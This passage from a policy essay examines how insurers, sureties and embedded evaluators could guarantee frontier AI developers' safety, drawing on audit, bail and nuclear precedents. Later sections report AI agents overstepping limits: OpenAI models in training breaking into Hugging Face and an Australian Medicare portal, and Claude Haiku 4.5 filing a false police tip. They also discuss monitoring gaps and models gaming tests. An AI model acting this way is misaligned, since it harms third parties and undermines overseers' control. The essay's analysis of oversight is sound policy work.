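Like Ronen's plan, Weil's plan for AI lets the insurer hire the evaluators. Publishing the premiums would be a useful addition, because customers and governments could then compare developers. But in both schemes the company still chooses its insurer, so it can shop for a lenient one instead of a lenient auditor. This is less dangerous with company accounts than with AI catastrophes, because mistakes in accounts often come to light. By 2001, more than 200 companies a year were correcting their accounts, according to Dontoh and colleagues, so a careless insurer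 would soon have claims to pay.

Shopping around can do harm even if no insurer is lenient on purpose. Weil points out that an insurer that charges too much will lose the client. Suppose five insurers honestly estimate a developer's chance of a serious accident, and their estimates range from 1% to 5%. The developer will probably buy from the insurer that estimated 1%, because its premium is the lowest. If the true chance is near the middle of the range, that premium is much too low.

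### A market with very few clients

Andersen could have survived without Enron, but a guarantor that specialises in frontier AI might not survive the loss of a client. If six developers were split equally among three guarantors, each guarantor would lose half its income when one client left. A large general insurer would lose very little of its income, which is an argument for using one. But specialists tend to be better at preventing losses, as Trout found. Even in a large insurer, the AI department might depend on two or three developers as much as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

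A guarantor with few clients also has less reason to protect its reputation. Suppose again that each client is worth $30 million, and that clearing an unsafe one carries a 2% chance of a scandal that drives away all the others. A guarantor with fifty clients has $1.47 billion of other business at risk, so its expected loss from clearing the unsafe client is about $29 million, almost as much as that client is worth. For a guarantor with two clients, the expected loss is only $600,000.

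On the other hand, a developer may have few other guarantors to turn to. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives where a few firms dominate the market, even if clients choose their auditors. But three agencies dominated credit ratings before 2008, and that was not enough to keep their ratings reliable.

### Assignment, pooled fees, rotation and mutuals

The American state bills and the FRONTIER Act let developers choose their verifiers. At least four measures could weaken or remove that choice, and some work better together.

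| Arrangement | Can a developer still reward leniency? | Main difficulty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lot | Not by choosing the guarantor | Needs several competent guarantors | Good results in Gujarat and Italy |
| Pool funded by a levy | Yes, if it still chooses who gets the fee | Somebody must set the fees | Worked in Gujarat with other changes |
| Fixed terms with rotation | Yes, if it chooses the next guarantor | Each newcomer has to learn the systems | Rotation alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest |
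| Mutual owned by developers | Not by leaving, but possibly through its vote | The owners control the inspectors | Indirect, from other industries |

Italy has tried assignment by lot on a larger scale. Mayors there used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' finances. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied a 2011 reform that replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, so Vannutelli could compare towns that switched early with those that had not yet switched. The reform increased debt repayments by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%, mostly because towns collected more property tax.

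The Italian reform changed how towns got their auditors but left the rules on pay alone, so it helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of pay, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. Before the reform, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term, and afterwards only 1% were. The reform had a larger effect in towns whose last hand-picked auditor was in a first term and could still be reappointed. This suggests that control over reappointment influences auditors even when their pay hardly varies. However, the reform changed more than incentives, because it also brought in new auditors with fewer local ties.

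Italy has more than 150,000 accountants who can do this work, whereas few firms could evaluate a frontier model. A draw between three verifiers could still be useful, because a verifier's next assignment would not depend on pleasing the developer. But if only one of the three understands a particular danger, the draw will usually pick one of the others. In another version of the study, Vannutelli found that the benefits rose with the auditor's expertise. A government could reduce this problem by licensing only firms that pass a demanding test, or by assigning a team from more than one firm.

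Assignment by lot suits auditors better than insurers. An insurer that knows the developer must buy from it can charge what it likes, so the government would have to set the premium, a judgement Weil wants to leave to the market. One compromise would be to assign the evaluator by lot, give its report to every interested insurer, and let them compete on price. The developer could then choose the most optimistic insurer, but not the evaluator whose report that insurer relied on.

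A levy on all developers could pay the evaluators. It would have to cover the cost of proper work, as the flat fee in Gujarat did, and developers should have no power to cut it after a bad report. The levy would be of little use if developers still chose which evaluator received the money, because a lenient evaluator would collect more of it.

Rotation has a similar weakness. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years with a plant, but an auditor known to be lenient could expect other plants to hire it next. Fixed terms are more useful when someone other than the client picks the successor and the client cannot dismiss the guarantor early. The terms should probably be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as a guarantor would certainly need with a frontier developer's systems.

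Clients tend to resist losing the right to choose who checks them. In 2019 large Italian towns won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees. After the 2008 crisis, American law required the SEC to study a system for assigning credit-rating agencies to complex products, and to set one up if it found this necessary or appropriate. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC compared assignment with two alternatives in December 2012 and recommended a roundtable. Issuers kept their choice. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports on a study that found that ratings used in part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate risk. The finding does not prove that client choice is to blame.

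A mutual of the kind Trout proposes would stop developers from shopping around because it would be the only insurer, but the developers who own it might vote for lenient inspections. With five members and equal votes, three could drop a safety requirement. If votes were proportional to premiums, the largest developer might need the support of only one other member.

The mutual's inspectors might fear losing their jobs, even though they would have no client to lose. To protect them, its rules could give outsiders a majority on the board and require a regulator's consent before members could dismiss the chief inspector or cut the inspection budget. Outside directors would also help with trade secrets, because a developer may hesitate to show an unreleased model to inspectors who work for its competitors.

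## Whether the guarantor would bear the loss

A guarantor that the developer cannot dismiss has no reason to hide a fault, but it may have little reason to look for one. How thoroughly it searches depends on its net exposure. A bail bondsman's exposure has fewer parts than an AI insurer's. It is the face value of the bond, minus whatever the family has pledged and whatever the court is likely to forgive.

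Let *D* be the damages a developer owes after an accident, *P* the limit of its insurance policy, *K* the capital the insurer has to pay with, *e* the chance that a court enforces the claim, and *R* the amount the insurer can recover from the developer after paying. The insurer's net exposure to that accident is

*L* = *e* × (min(*D*, *P*, *K*) − *R*),

where "min" means the smallest of the three amounts.

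A hypothetical insurer with $5 billion of capital sells a developer a policy with a $500 million limit and no right of recourse. In this example, courts enforce 60% of valid claims. In an ordinary accident, one of the developer's AI agents wipes a hospital group's records and does $40 million of damage. In a catastrophe, its model helps attackers shut down an electricity grid, which costs $50 billion.

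| Accident | Damages owed | Most the insurer would pay | Net exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records lost | $40 million | $40 million | $24 million |
| The same, but twice as bad | $80 million | $80 million | $48 million |
| Grid shut down | $50 billion | $500 million | $300 million |
| The same, but twice as bad | $100 billion | $500 million | $300 million |

Suppose the insurer can spend $2 million a year on inspections that cut the chance of the hospital accident from 20% to 10%. These inspections save the insurer an average of $2.4 million a year, so it pays for them. Another $2 million a year of inspections would cut the chance of the grid attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. They would spare the public an average of $50 million a year but save the insurer only $300,000, so it turns them down. It would do the same even if the attack did $100 billion of damage.

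Without the policy limit, the insurer's exposure to the grid attack would rise to $3 billion, or 60% of its capital, and the second set of inspections would save it $3 million a year. But if victims had only a 20% chance of proving that the model was involved, the inspections would save only $1 million and the insurer would again refuse them. Also, only the capital of the company that signed the policy counts, and that company may be a thinly funded subsidiary of a famous group.

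### Too much recourse or too little

A surety bond with full recourse would leave the guarantor with almost no exposure to loss if the developer is rich. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A surety that guaranteed $2 billion of Anthropic's liabilities could expect to recover everything it paid out, so it would mainly want to know whether Anthropic would stay solvent. It would care less about safety tests than about Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

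If the surety could recover from the developer whatever it paid out, the developer would still bear the whole loss and have as much reason to be careful as before. Victims would have a second company to collect from, but nobody new would be watching the developer. The right to recover is worth less against a start-up with few assets, so a surety would have the most reason to monitor the poorest developers.

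Ordinary insurance has the opposite fault. If a developer with $131 billion buys $2 billion of cover with no deductible, it stops paying for harm it could easily afford. Trout notes that the potential for moral hazard depends mainly on the policy limit. A higher limit therefore gives the insurer more reason to inspect, but it also gives the developer less reason to take care unless carelessness raises its premium. For this reason, Weil wants compulsory insurance to include cost-sharing.

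A $1 billion loss could fall in several ways, assuming that the policy is large enough to cover it.

| Arrangement | Developer bears | Outside guarantor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond with full recourse | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Insurance with no deductible | Only the premium | $1 billion |
| Insurance with a $300 million deductible | $300 million | $700 million |
| Bond on which the guarantor must keep 20% of the loss | $800 million | $200 million |
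| Captive insurer | $1 billion, through its subsidiary | Nothing |

A deductible is the simplest compromise. The developer pays for all harm up to $300 million, so it has a full incentive to prevent small accidents, but it pays nothing extra if a large accident gets worse. The deductible also has to suit the developer's wealth, because a rich company would hardly notice $10 million and a start-up might be unable to pay $300 million. If the start-up couldn't pay, victims would not be fully compensated unless the insurer had to pay them first and then bill the start-up.

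With a percentage share, both parties lose more as the harm grows. The law could let a guarantor recover 80% of what it pays but make it bear the other 20%. The law would also have to stop the guarantor from passing its share to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Similarly, after the 2008 financial crisis, American and European rules made many firms that turn loans into securities keep at least 5% of the credit risk, and limited how they could hedge it. English bail law goes further and bans any repayment of a surety. A partial ban would deter fewer guarantors than a full one, but it would also weaken their motive. If the insurer in the grid example could recover 80%, its exposure would fall from $300 million to $60 million.

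A captive insurer is owned by the developer it insures, so the developer still bears the loss. OpenAI has discussed setting one up, according to a Reuters account of *Financial Times* reporting (Dey, 2025). Money locked in a captive is available to victims even if the parent company has spent the rest. But the developer would be inspecting itself. Trout would therefore not let developers meet an insurance mandate through a captive that insures only its parent.

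Such a ban would have to account for fronting, a common arrangement in which an outside insurer issues the policy and then reinsures most or all of it with the client's captive. The policy carries an independent insurer's name, but that insurer has little to lose as long as the captive can pay. A regulator would have to trace the loss through the reinsurance contracts to find out who would bear it.

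### The insurance market in December 2026

An insurer can avoid bearing any AI losses by excluding AI from its policies. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to do so, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim that results from the use of AI in any form. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that, by November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes.

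The largest group of insurers has neither accepted AI losses nor excluded them, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). The finding comes from Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, who spent much of 2026 reading insurers' filings, lawsuits and state laws. They identified this group by elimination, so its size is uncertain.

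An insurance policy that does not mention AI may well have to pay for an AI accident. But an insurer that has not considered this risk has not priced it and will not inspect anyone because of it. The head of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, told S&P Global that many insurers are unaware they could face claims from people injured through the use of AI. Testudo profits when companies worry about gaps in their cover, but the RAND research supports the claim.

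Testudo's product covers companies when their generative AI systems cause harm, a market its head calls a "fairly unique niche". Trout names three other start-ups in the field: Armilla AI, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These start-ups may learn to judge AI systems well, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' security.

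*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (*Financial Times*, October 2025) reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with its policy. Another person said the figure was much lower. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the multibillion-dollar lawsuits it faced. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even $300 million was only 0.5% of what it had raised.

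Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the newspaper insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide AI models. He said they could not afford a mistake by one provider that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", meaning one that hit many clients at once.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has since described the same problem from the buyer's side. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

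Anthropic also discloses that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover such harm (reported in EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The lack of expertise may matter more, because a government can add money to an insurance market, but an insurer that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one would monitor badly even with billions at stake.

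These warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits by listing everything that might go wrong, though Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down. The warnings are better evidence about insurance, because they agree with Kalinich's account and with Trout's estimate that the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million.

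According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given indemnities with no upper limit, which make it the guarantor of other people's losses under those contracts.

Anthropic says on the first page of the filing that it is a public benefit corporation. The law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This requirement allows its directors to spend money on safety that shareholders might prefer to keep, but it does not set aside money for people a model injures or give outsiders a reason to check on the company.

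### Beyond the reach of insurance

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much. Weil concedes that an insurer facing losses on that scale would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

That is a slight exaggeration, since an insurer with $5 billion of capital would lose all of it, while an auditor might lose nothing. But if the chance of the catastrophe is one in 10,000 a year, the insurer's average loss is at most $500,000 a year, and the public's is $1.6 billion. Several proposals try to make someone else care about the difference between those losses.

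| Proposal | Who gains a reason to monitor | Who loses one |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style pool with capped liability | The other members | The member that causes the accident |
| Shared liability for what the culprit cannot pay | The culprit's rivals | Nobody, if the culprit pays first |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, before they buy | The developer whose losses the bond covers |
| Government backstop | The government | Insurers and developers, for the part the government pays |
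| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, and its insurer if the policy covers them | Anyone who would otherwise have reported the near miss |

### Nuclear pools and shared liability

American nuclear power has the longest experience of this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large nuclear plant must carry private liability insurance, set at $500 million per site since January 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large commercial reactors must contribute afterwards. They owe at most about $166 million for each reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this would raise nearly $16 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the charges for inflation every five years and last did so in 2023. The operators owe nothing beyond these charges, although Congress has undertaken to consider further help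 for victims.

The retrospective charge gives every operator a reason to care how the others run their reactors. But an operator with one reactor would pay only about 1% of the charges for its own accident. The cap also gives the operator less reason to avoid harming its neighbours, although it would still lose an expensive reactor.

The charges alone do not seem to have made operators police one another. Congress introduced them in 1975, at $5 million per reactor, but the operators set up a joint inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million over that accident, within their own layer of cover, so the operators have never had to pay a retrospective charge. A much larger charge might have had more effect, but fear of another accident and of stricter regulation seems to explain the inspections better.

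A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If six developers split every charge equally, the one that caused the accident would pay a sixth, compared with about 1% for the owner of one reactor. The smaller pool would therefore leave each member with more incentive to take care and more reason to watch the other five.

Weil suggests shared residual liability, in which every frontier developer would owe part of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. The effect depends on who pays first. Suppose an accident does $200 billion of damage and the developer responsible has $130 billion. If that developer must pay first, until its money is gone, it has as much reason to be careful as it would without the scheme. Five rivals would then owe $14 billion each for the rest. Cutting the annual chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $14 million a year to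 each rival, compared with $300,000 for the insurer in the grid example.

This is the strongest incentive that any of these proposals gives an outside monitor. But each rival would prefer the other four to pay for the inspections, so the developers would probably need a joint inspectorate. A rival might also exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch. A catastrophe that made payment due could reduce the value of every AI company, leaving the rivals unable to pay what they owed. The scheme might not cover a developer in another country.

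### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money to cover the losses. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

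Because investors hand over the money at the start, the guarantee does not depend on their staying solvent. This is an advantage over an insurer's promise, but the amounts would be small. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would demand an extra four to six times that, making a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million, which is at most 1% of the $50 billion grid loss. AI Frontiers suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

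Investors would have good reason to study a developer before buying its bond, but little power over it afterwards. AI Frontiers therefore proposes tying part of the coupon to an independent safety index, so that safer developers would pay less. On $100 million of cover, a coupon of 10% instead of 14% would save a developer $4 million a year, which is unlikely to persuade it to delay releasing a frontier model. The index would also need protection from the pressures that distorted credit ratings.

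AI Frontiers also suggests that investors could bet against technology shares while holding the bonds, since those shares would probably fall after an AI catastrophe. This would make the bonds easier to sell. But an investor whose gains from that bet fully offset its losses on the bonds has no financial reason to care whether the catastrophe happens.

Whether the guarantor would bear the loss depends heavily on what triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but a catastrophe might occur without meeting it. Payment could instead depend on the whole industry's AI losses passing a threshold, which would avoid disputes over whose model was at fault. AI Frontiers acknowledges that this would spread the cost of one developer's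 carelessness across the others and weaken that developer's incentive to be safe.

AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors did not understand the trigger.

### Government backstops

Governments can pay for losses when nobody else can. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the Act's 2019 renewal, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the remaining losses and the insurer 20%, up to $100 billion a year for the whole programme. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $5 billion in terrorism claims would pay about $1.2 billion,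 and the government would pay about $3.8 billion.

Weil would consider a similar backstop for AI, with a cap scaled to the danger. Its effect on monitoring depends on what insurers would do without it. If they would otherwise exclude catastrophes, requiring them to offer cover and bear a fifth of the loss would give them a reason to monitor developers. If they would have covered the loss anyway, the backstop would reduce their reason to inspect. A backstop that paid everything above a threshold would reduce it more than one that left insurers paying a share of every extra dollar of loss.

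AI also differs from terrorism because a developer, unlike the owner of a bombed building, makes decisions that affect how great the danger is. A promise of public money is therefore more likely to make the developer careless. Trout calls this "charity hazard", and an expected bailout can cause it even without a formal promise. The government could reduce the problem by charging developers in advance according to their risk. It would then have money at stake and a reason to inspect them itself, but it would also need the expertise that Weil hopes to get from insurers.

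The terrorism programme has a cheaper feature that could be copied sooner. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how officials give insurers a hypothetical disaster, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms, and ask how much they would have to pay. It proposes a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. This could show insurers whose policies are silent on AI how much exposure they already have, without adding to it.

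### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could also make developers pay for catastrophes that almost happened. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $5 million of damage before engineers stop it, and a court finds that the agent had a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. Weil would add punitive damages of $500 million to reflect that risk, and a large developer could pay that much.

The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. A court that put the probability at one in a thousand would award $50 million. A developer would still have an incentive to reduce the risk, but jurors would have to make the same estimate that insurers and regulators struggle with.

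Some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurance pay punitive damages. Where that rule applies, the developer has a strong reason to prevent near misses but its insurer has none. Where insurance can pay punitive damages, the insurer has a reason to inspect the developer, but also to help it keep near misses quiet.

Large awards could therefore make near misses harder to learn from. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems. Pilots use that system partly because the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for those who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A developer that reported a near miss to an AI database might give a plaintiff the evidence for a $500 million award. A legislature that wanted both large awards and near-miss reports could keep the reports out of court,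 or reduce the damages for developers that reported promptly and increase them for those that hid what happened.

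## Whether breaches would be found and acted on

A guarantor can act on a breach only if somebody notices it. Unsafe AI development may be hidden inside a company, open to dispute and impossible to undo, unlike a defendant's missed court date, which is obvious and can often be put right.

The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the bond. Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by dropping a safeguard, outsiders would find out one time in ten, and the developer would have to repay its guarantor in full. A $100 million bond would then cost the developer only $10 million on average, so it would profit by cheating. Cheating would no longer pay if the bond were raised above $200 million, or if inspections raised the chance of discovery above 20%.

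### Duties a guarantor could underwrite

| Duty | How a breach would come to light | Likely dispute | Can the developer repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a safety report by a set date | The report does not arrive | Little, unless the bond also covers accuracy | Yes, by filing late |
| Keep a stated safeguard, such as monitoring every training run | Somebody checks the developer's records | Whether a brief or partial lapse counts | Usually, if nobody has been hurt yet |
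| Cause no harm above $100 million | A victim notices the harm and traces it to a model | The cause and the amount | Rarely |

Of these, filing a report is most like turning up in court, but a report can be on time and still be poor. In May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about the danger of its models automating research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this (METR 2026). Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A guarantor of punctual filing would owe nothing here, but a guarantor of accurate filing would have to decide whether a correct conclusion with weak support is a breach.

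A promise with a numerical threshold can still be hard to enforce. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a bond had required extra precautions once the factor reached two, the guarantor's liability would have depended on a difference of 0.03 in a quantity that nobody can measure that precisely.

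Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on a test only because training taught it to game the test.

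This is a strong objection to guaranteeing that a model is safe. It is weaker against guaranteeing a stated safeguard, because an inspector can check whether a monitoring system was running without knowing what the model would have done unmonitored. But a developer could keep every safeguard it promised and still cause a disaster that none of them was designed to prevent.

### Access for a guarantor

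To check a safeguard, a guarantor would need records from training and internal use, the freedom to question staff, and the right to return unannounced. Testing the finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the incident's history supports its argument.

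*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members received company equipment and desks, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and has the final say on what belongs in them.

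A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026), gives more of the terms of METR's access. Anthropic withholds customer data, details of its models' architecture and legally privileged material. METR keeps the right to state publicly how much access it actually had. Anthropic's other evaluators are on more restrictive terms. At the lowest of its three access levels, an evaluator sees only what Anthropic chooses and needs permission to publish.

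The exception for legal privilege could be a serious problem for a guarantor. If Anthropic's lawyers hired the investigators after an accident, as companies' lawyers often do after a cyberattack, METR might not have access to the best account of what went wrong.

Redactions can also leave outsiders with a conclusion they cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep the information from helping other developers. That is a legitimate worry, but an insurer could not set a premium from the published version alone. It would need the full version, under a duty of confidentiality.

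### OpenAI's assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
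|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably its monitoring later | Its findings, after redaction |
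| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | A report, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for good results.)

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay makes sense when a finding would help attackers, but a guarantor should be told of the finding immediately, because its money is at risk in the meantime.

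Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI may redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

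Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the limits of its arrangement. The work lasts six weeks from early December, OpenAI must approve the staff, and Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can request more access and will report what OpenAI refuses. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A guarantor would also want a copy, because that committee belongs to the organisation under examination.

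In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the programme's assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

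None of these evaluators guarantees the developer's conduct. METR and the others have not promised to pay if an Anthropic or OpenAI model injures somebody, and they cannot order anyone to stop. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and the two organisations' staff are too close socially. The point about authority is hard to dispute, but social closeness did not prevent METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold. A guarantor relying on evaluators like these would need a contract or a law that secured their access to the company for as long as the guarantee lasted.

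### Three incidents in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face came to light because Hugging Face noticed it. The company disclosed the incident, and the following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Rahmoune's *Hack de Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise what had happened.

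There had been earlier signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, traces the trouble to a training run that began on 7 May. Within days, agents were misusing an internal system. The misuse caused an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI repaired the system. OpenAI learned that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face only when it contacted the company after its own investigation.

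A guarantor reading OpenAI's monitoring reports in May would probably have learned nothing. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR's tests began. A guarantor that asked which activities were monitored might have discovered this gap well before the break-in. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its most capable models. METR could probably also have found the agents' behaviour in the records it can now see, but only if it had been looking at the right run.

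In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A guarantor would want to know whether OpenAI missed the breach for months or found it and delayed reporting it, because better monitoring would solve only the first problem. OpenAI's current assessors would have seen the breach only if their agreed scope happened to include the agent's records.

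In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incident itself, but that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. METR's staff might have used their access to find the tip sooner. But Anthropic's employees already had that access and took weeks to notice, so six more people with the same tools would have needed to know where to look.

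### What a guarantor can do about a breach

A bondsman who loses confidence in a client can surrender them to jail. This ends the bondsman's risk and gives the court the defendant it wants present for trial. When an insurer cancels a policy, it limits its own future losses, but the AI model keeps running.

The insurer's milder options are to raise the premium or to require a fix. A higher premium may achieve little when developers are racing to launch. A developer that expects to earn an extra $500 million by launching a month early would not wait to save $60 million in premiums. Requiring a fix by a certain date is more promising, especially for a safeguard that the developer can restore in an afternoon, but the developer is likely to comply only if it takes the insurer's threat to cancel seriously.

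Cancelling a developer's cover forces it to stop only if operating without cover is unlawful, as it is for drivers. Weil's plan would apply the same rule to frontier developers, but legislators would still have to decide which activities an uninsured developer must stop. A ban on selling uninsured models would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI had not released. Even a ban on training would not retrieve a model that thieves had copied or withdraw one that anyone could download.

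An insurer might also hesitate to use such a power, because cancelling would shut down one of its largest clients, perhaps on the basis of an inspector's opinion, and the client would sue. A law could make this easier by having the insurer report the fault to a regulator with the authority to suspend the developer's work. The regulator would then be responsible for the order.

Guarantors also need a reason to report the faults they find. Suppose an insurer has guaranteed a safeguard for $50 million and discovers that the developer has let it lapse. If the insurer reports the lapse, it owes $50 million. If it says nothing and there is a 20% chance that someone else finds out, it expects to lose $10 million, so it keeps quiet. Bail avoids this problem with its grace period, which rewards a bondsman for finding the defendant. A bond on a safeguard could likewise charge only $2 million for a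 lapse that the guarantor reported and the developer repaired within 30 days. Reporting would then cost the insurer $2 million, less than the $10 million it expects to lose by keeping quiet. The small charge would still be needed, because a developer that could repair every lapse without penalty would have little reason to avoid one.

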